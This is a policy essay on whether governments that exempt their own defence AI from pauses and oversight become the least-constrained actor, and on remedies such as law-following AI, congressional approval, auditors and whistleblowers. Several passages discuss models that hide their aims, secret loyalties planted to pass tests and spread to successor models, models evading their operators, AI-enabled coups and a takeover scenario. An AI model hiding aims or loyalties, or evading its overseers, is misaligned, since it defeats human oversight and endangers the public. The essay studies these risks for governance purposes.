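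Scher and colleagues propose that the two countries build trust in stages. They would begin with a declaration on responsible use, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, then warn each other of large training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing the inspection methods. Each step would give a suspicious government some evidence before it had to give up anything important. The weakness is that secret facilities could multiply while the countries were still exchanging reports. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run facilities probably did not exist yet, which they regard as a reason to start early.

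A pause on companies alone might still slow armies down until governments had hired the researchers and taken over the chips.

Critics fear that enforcing a pause would lead to tyranny. Miotti replies in the interview that states already forbid people to build nuclear weapons in their backyards without becoming totalitarian. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Both replies have some force, but neither is very reassuring if the state keeps an exemption, because it would then have both the surveillance powers that critics fear and the technology. For anyone worried about tyranny, including the state in the pause is at least as important as enforcing it.

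### How far diplomacy had gone by December 2026

By early December 2026, no international agreement limited the size or ability of the models a government could train. Diplomats had concentrated on the narrower question of whether people must stay in charge when militaries use AI.

The UN work is the oldest of these efforts and deals directly with armed forces. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had 128 parties in 2024. An earlier protocol to the convention prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, so states have agreed before to bind their armies while a weapon was still new. But the group discussing autonomous weapons works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. It had not produced one by the end of 2025. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding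 treaty by 2026.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports in its 2026 yearbook that the discussion has widened since 2023 from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. Diplomats have taken up the broader subject in the General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, the third of which was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. A treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict what an army does with a model on the battlefield, but it would not necessarily stop that army from training a stronger one.

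The United States and China have put very little in writing. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this in its account of the meeting. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen that November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written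 statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, nobody can say whether "involved" means choosing each target or merely approving a list drawn up by a machine, and neither side has accepted a way to check compliance.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives the compact a better starting point than a treaty among states without frontier laboratories. If its drafters follow the Council of Europe treaty, they will leave defence out. Independent checks would then apply to companies that sell models to armies, but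 might not apply to models that armies train themselves.

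## The government as the least-constrained actor: the scenario and proposed remedies

If governments exclude defence from an international agreement, as most have done in their own AI laws, a government could become the least-constrained actor, meaning the developer or user of AI subject to the fewest enforceable outside rules. The argument that this would be dangerous has four premises.

1. Licensing, pauses and other controls slow private developers.
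2. The same controls do not apply to the state.
3. The state has the money, computing power and legal authority to carry on.
4. Secrecy makes it less likely that anyone will notice and correct the state's mistakes or abuses.

If all four are true, the argument runs, the greatest danger from AI moves from companies to the government.

### Testing the premises

In 2026 the US government delayed the release of private models but did not stop companies from training them. The export controls on Anthropic and the delay to GPT-5.6 were both temporary, and the review process was otherwise voluntary. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the review was meant to let developers fix flaws before release. Private development would slow enough to support the argument only under compulsory licensing of training or a pause. Release delays still matter because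 officials may be using a model while the public waits for it, so the government can gain an advantage without building anything.

The exemption is easier to establish, because the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe treaty and the main bills in Congress do not cover much of what a defence laboratory does. Constitutions, human-rights law and criminal law still apply, but courts usually enforce them after someone has been harmed.

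The premise about money and computing power fits 2026 badly, because private laboratories, not governments, led development. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes several companies competing for the lead at the start of the year. In June the White House issued NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering security agencies to change how they buy AI to close the "capability gap" between their staff and the public, which implies that the public had better tools. Breaking Defense noted that the memorandum allowed a waiver for Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using although the Pentagon had blacklisted its supplier, Anthropic.

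A government has the legal authority to put its own orders for computing power ahead of everyone else's, and a pause that exempted defence would put thousands of researchers out of work, whom the government could then hire. The premise that the government is the least-constrained actor describes 2026 poorly, but it is a reasonable forecast of what would follow a strict pause, partly because the pause would help make it true.

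The law professor Ashley Deeks describes national-security AI as a "double black box", in which traditional secrecy surrounds AI systems that are themselves hard to understand (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025, *The Double Black Box*, a podcast about her book). The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that AI blurs who is responsible for an error and weakens two informal checks on the executive, leaks and rivalry between agencies. The Government Accountability Office was still able to examine the Pentagon's AI projects in 2026, so the secrecy is not total, and companies hide things too.

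Even if all four premises are true, a pause might reduce the total danger. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe (the numbers are invented). The chance that at least one of them causes one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If a pause stops all five and leaves an exempt state project with a 5 percent chance, the total risk falls even though the state project is more dangerous than any one of the companies was. The pause increases the risk only if secrecy and haste push the state project's chance above 9.6 percent, nearly five times that of a single company.

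That threshold is probably too high. Companies use similar methods and might all miss the same flaw, so their risks are not independent. In the extreme case, where they would all fail together, five companies would be no more dangerous than one, and a state project with a risk above 2 percent would cancel the benefit of the pause.

The argument is therefore best read as a warning against one combination of policies, in which a government strictly limits private training, exempts its own defence work, and then hires the people and takes over the chips that the limits have left idle.

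### How an exempt project could lose control of a model

Any laboratory will find it hard to catch a model that hides its aims, because the model's testers often share its trainers' assumptions. Outside testers bring different methods and have no launch date to meet. An exempt project could have its own testing team, but the team's managers would probably also be responsible for the schedule.

Competitors provide a cruder check. Once a company sells a model, rivals and customers try to make it fail, and when they find a flaw, other companies check their own models for it. Nobody outside a classified project can try its model. The project could learn from flaws that companies published, at least until a pause stopped those companies' work, but the companies could not learn from the project's failures.

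The press matters mainly because insiders can take warnings to it. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a whistleblower gives a newspaper a memo about signs of misalignment in the leading company's best model, and the outcry leads to government oversight. Anyone who leaked such a memo from a classified project would risk prison, and reporters would struggle to confirm it.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, and the prospect of being sued encourages care, though courts rarely prevent an accident. The US government, however, can withhold documents that it says contain state secrets. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after an Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment crashed and killed three civilian engineers, among others. The engineers' widows never got the accident report in court. The report,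 which became public about half a century later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

An exempt project doesn't have to release a model to earn revenue, as a company does, and it can guard the model's weights better. These advantages help only if the project's managers recognise the danger, and the project lacks the checks most likely to reveal what they have overlooked.

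### How officials could misuse a model that works

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power, and in all of them the AI does what somebody designed it to do.

Leaders could use AI to replace people who might refuse orders. A president who wants to ignore an election result now needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, stall or call a reporter. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that subordinates may also fear prosecution under the next president, whereas an AI system would not. AI could also act too quickly for a court to intervene, and could conceal which agency was behind a cyberattack on a rival politician. Plotters would not need to replace a whole army with machines, since past coups have succeeded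 with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows how replacing a human official with an AI system could remove the legal consequences of misconduct. In its example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil-rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system running the prison does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it, because the law allows suits only against a "person". The medical staff are not liable either, because the system deceived them, and the state may be immune.

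A second danger is that someone with control over training could make a model secretly loyal to one person. The model would behave normally in tests and daily work, then serve that person when the chance came. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so such a model could pass its loyalty on without further human help, and the armed forces might install the successor themselves. A company executive could plant such a loyalty in a model sold to the army as easily as a president's aide could. Governments therefore have a selfish reason to want outside testers, and exempting their own systems makes them easier targets.

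The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. A few officials with sole use of the best model could plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than anyone else. They could also run many copies at once, giving them the equivalent of a large staff that no legislature had approved. The early access that developers may give officials under the June executive order is brief, but even a month could matter in a disputed election if AI were improving very quickly.

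These mechanisms are plausible, but they don't establish how likely a coup is. Armies and police forces still consisted mostly of people in 2026, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter acknowledge that AI had not yet transformed how the executive branch works. Company leaders could also use hidden loyalties and exclusive access. An exemption matters most for a head of state, who already commands the forces that a company would have to subvert.

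### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* shows how AI can still be misused after the problem of controlling it is solved. After a leak, the government and the leading company, called OpenBrain, set up an oversight committee of company leaders and officials. In one ending, the committee continues with the suspect model because it fears losing to China, and AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon.

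In the other ending, the committee slows down. According to the summary of AI 2027, the government combines the leading American projects and outside researchers join the alignment work. The developers switch to a design that lets people monitor the model's reasoning, and they eventually build a superintelligence that obeys senior company leaders and officials.

Humanity survives in that ending, but a handful of people, few of them elected, hold power over everyone else. They can check one another, which makes it harder for one person to take over but doesn't stop them from acting together. They allow a mostly fair election in 2028, but the scenario leaves open whether they will later hand their power to democratic institutions or use AI to end democracy. The outside researchers in the scenario solve a technical problem but have no say over whom the finished system obeys.

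The AI Futures Project has since considered less centralised arrangements. Its 2026 story gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, each a month behind. According to Axios, the plan it published that July would have several companies in several countries scale up over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. More developers would make it harder for one committee to hold all the power, but someone would have to enforce the limits on all of them.

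### The case for trusting the government

Somebody will control very capable AI, and an elected government has a better claim to that control than a company does. It answers to voters, Congress and the courts. A judge, for example, blocked the order that every federal agency stop using Claude. NSPM-11 refers to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. Company executives answer mainly to boards and investors, who want a return.

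Obedient AI could even make government more democratic in one respect, because it would not stall policies that voters chose, as unelected career officials can. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter accept that helping a president carry out an agenda has significant benefits, and that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction should restrain a president.

A state can also be too weak. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society, and that AGI could upset it by producing either a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone or an "absent Leviathan" that cannot govern private groups armed with AGI. A government that regulates AI but has no advanced AI itself might become the second kind. The article on law-following AI notes that people may become unable to judge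 without help whether an advanced system is behaving well, so a government might need trusted AI to oversee a company's untrusted AI. It might also need AI to keep up with foreign rivals who had no scruples about using it.

Some of this work also has to stay secret, so that enemies don't learn where military systems fail.

These are good reasons for a government to have powerful AI, but much weaker reasons for nobody to inspect it. Police carry weapons to enforce the law, and the law still governs when they may shoot. Democratic accountability is also slow and depends on information. Voters can't punish a decision they never hear about, and a court needs a plaintiff who knows what happened. A company answers to fewer institutions than a government, but its customers and regulators may know more about its models than Congress knows about a classified one.

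### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-risk government jobs be "law-following". An agent would serve its users loyally within the law but refuse to break core constitutional and criminal law for them. It would have to pass an evaluation of how reliably it obeyed the law before an agency could deploy it. Engineers would not need to translate statutes into code, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language.

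Under the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's central innovation as letting an AI system bear legal duties without becoming a legal person with rights. Because an AI system has no money to pay damages, the proposal also includes remedies against the government. Courts could set aside official decisions traceable to lawless agents, and Congress could let victims sue the federal government.

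An example in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) shows the value and limits of law-following AI. An AI system combines purchased data, security-camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications to find possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. A law-following system would refuse a president's order to invent evidence against an opponent. But if the president had it examine the other party's donors first, it would probably find some real offences. Selective prosecution can be illegal, but defendants rarely prove it, and the system might have no evidence of the motive. O'Keefe concedes that law-following AI cannot close such loopholes, because whatever the law does not forbid remains legal.

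The proposal assumes that a model that obeys the law in tests will also obey it afterwards, and that the agency will not retrain it. NSPM-11 calls for AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. An agency with this control may be able to train away the model's refusals. But the memorandum also requires AI to operate within the law, so an agency could adopt law-following systems under the existing policy.

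A president could also get around an AI system's refusals through legal advice. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. Its 2002 memos, which the department later withdrew, advised that brutal interrogation methods were lawful. If the system accepts such opinions as law, a president with compliant lawyers can decide what it refuses. But designing it to reject them would let it overrule an elected government's legal advisers, which would give its designers a good deal of political power.

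Strict obedience to the law could cause trouble too. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists "perfect enforcement" among the risks that scholars discussed. Many laws are tolerable only because officials do not apply them to every minor breach.

### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe's 2026 article proposes that Congress approve the most dangerous government uses of AI one at a time. Congress would first ban AI from a list of "protected use cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. To use a system for one of these, the president would have to submit a description of it, its safeguards, its authorised users and its test results. Congress could then permit that deployment by an ordinary law, perhaps with an expiry date. Officials who deliberately broke the ban,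 and suppliers who helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe compares congressional approval of government AI systems with the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system can do most of a department's work, its design matters at least as much as who runs the department. Approval would also let Congress judge things that are hard to write into a general rule, such as how a system behaves when the law is unclear.

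The proposal depends on Congress being able to understand what it is approving. O'Keefe would give Congress its own research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, security clearances, and secure computers on which members could try a prototype. O'Keefe admits that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, but thinks that automating the executive branch without congressional oversight would be disastrous.

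Gridlock would at least favour caution, because a system would stay banned until Congress acted. At present, a Congress that dislikes a president's use of AI usually needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Passing the ban would require the same majority unless a president agreed to sign it.

Once the ban existed, a president whose party controlled Congress might get approval. Without a majority, the administration could use the exceptions. O'Keefe would allow agencies to develop and test systems without approval, so officials might describe a programme that handled real cases as a long trial. They could also label a domestic investigation as foreign intelligence. The Justice Department, which would prosecute violations, answers to the president, who can also pardon federal crimes. O'Keefe models the penalties partly on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money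 that Congress has not provided, but prosecutors are not known to have brought a criminal case under it.

The exception for development also means that O'Keefe's scheme would not yet require approval during training or testing, when a model may first evade its operators. The scheme is a remedy for misuse, and a defence laboratory's experiments would need separate rules.

### Auditors, inspectors general and whistleblowers

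A security-cleared auditor from outside the agency could examine a copy of a classified model and the logs of its use. The same auditor could test whether the model deceived its operators and check whether they had used it on political opponents. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter raise the possibility of AI systems that audit government AI without revealing sensitive information. Such a system might report to Congress only that it had found a forbidden use in the logs.

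The remedy works only if the auditor sees the right model and logs. An agency could deny a clearance, decide that the auditor does not need certain information, or delay access until it has replaced the model. The nuclear safety board's troubles with the Department of Energy show how effective such obstruction can be. An agency that chooses and pays its own auditor could also hire one that asks few questions. Auditors employed by Congress would be harder to influence, though the executive branch would still hold the records.

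Inspectors general already work inside federal agencies, and extending their work to AI would require technical staff more than new laws. Inspectors general can expose a harmful deployment but cannot stop it, and they keep their jobs only as long as the president allows it.

In January 2025, Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September, a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again. A president can also avoid a fight by leaving the posts empty or filling them with temporary officials.

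Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors are not allowed to see. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter credit conscientious insiders with exposing the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. US law gives intelligence staff a route to Congress through their inspector general, and a statute could explicitly extend that route to AI dangers that have not yet caused harm.

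A 2019 complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine tested that route. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent, which should have sent it to Congress within days. The acting director of national intelligence held it back, and the Office of Legal Counsel advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The complaint reached Congress only because Atkinson was willing to risk his job by telling lawmakers that it existed. They received it about two weeks later, after the dispute had become public. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

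Whistleblowing also depends on a person knowing what happened. Agencies will build their AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it the work that a human colleague would be most likely to report. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could alert Congress automatically in suitable cases. That would replace some of the human witnesses, but Congress would soon ignore a system that sent false alarms, and a foreign spy might trick it into disclosing real secrets. The agency could also switch the feature off, unless someone outside the agency could check that it still worked.

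### Sharing access to the best models

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing powerful AI capabilities among several groups so that no small group has exclusive access. For the US government, that would mean giving Congress and the courts the same models as the executive. A congressional committee could use a model to search thousands of pages of agency records, and a judge could use one to analyse an emergency case in hours instead of days. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter suggest that the other branches, especially the courts, may need AI tools sooner than they would otherwise get them. They also ask whether government AI could comply automatically with court orders and subpoenas.

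The remedy assumes that legislators want to supervise the executive, which members of the president's party often do not. It also assumes that the shared model has no hidden loyalty. If it did, using it in both Congress and the Pentagon would make the problem worse, so the branches should probably buy from different developers and test one another's models.

Wider access also increases the risk of theft or misuse. Congress could limit that risk by keeping the most dangerous abilities in a few secure facilities under the joint control of both parties.

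A statute could require developers to offer each new model to Congress and the courts on the same day they offer it to the executive. But the president could veto funding for that access, or classify the most capable version and give the other branches an older one. A company that depended on Pentagon contracts might also hesitate to help Congress investigate the Pentagon.
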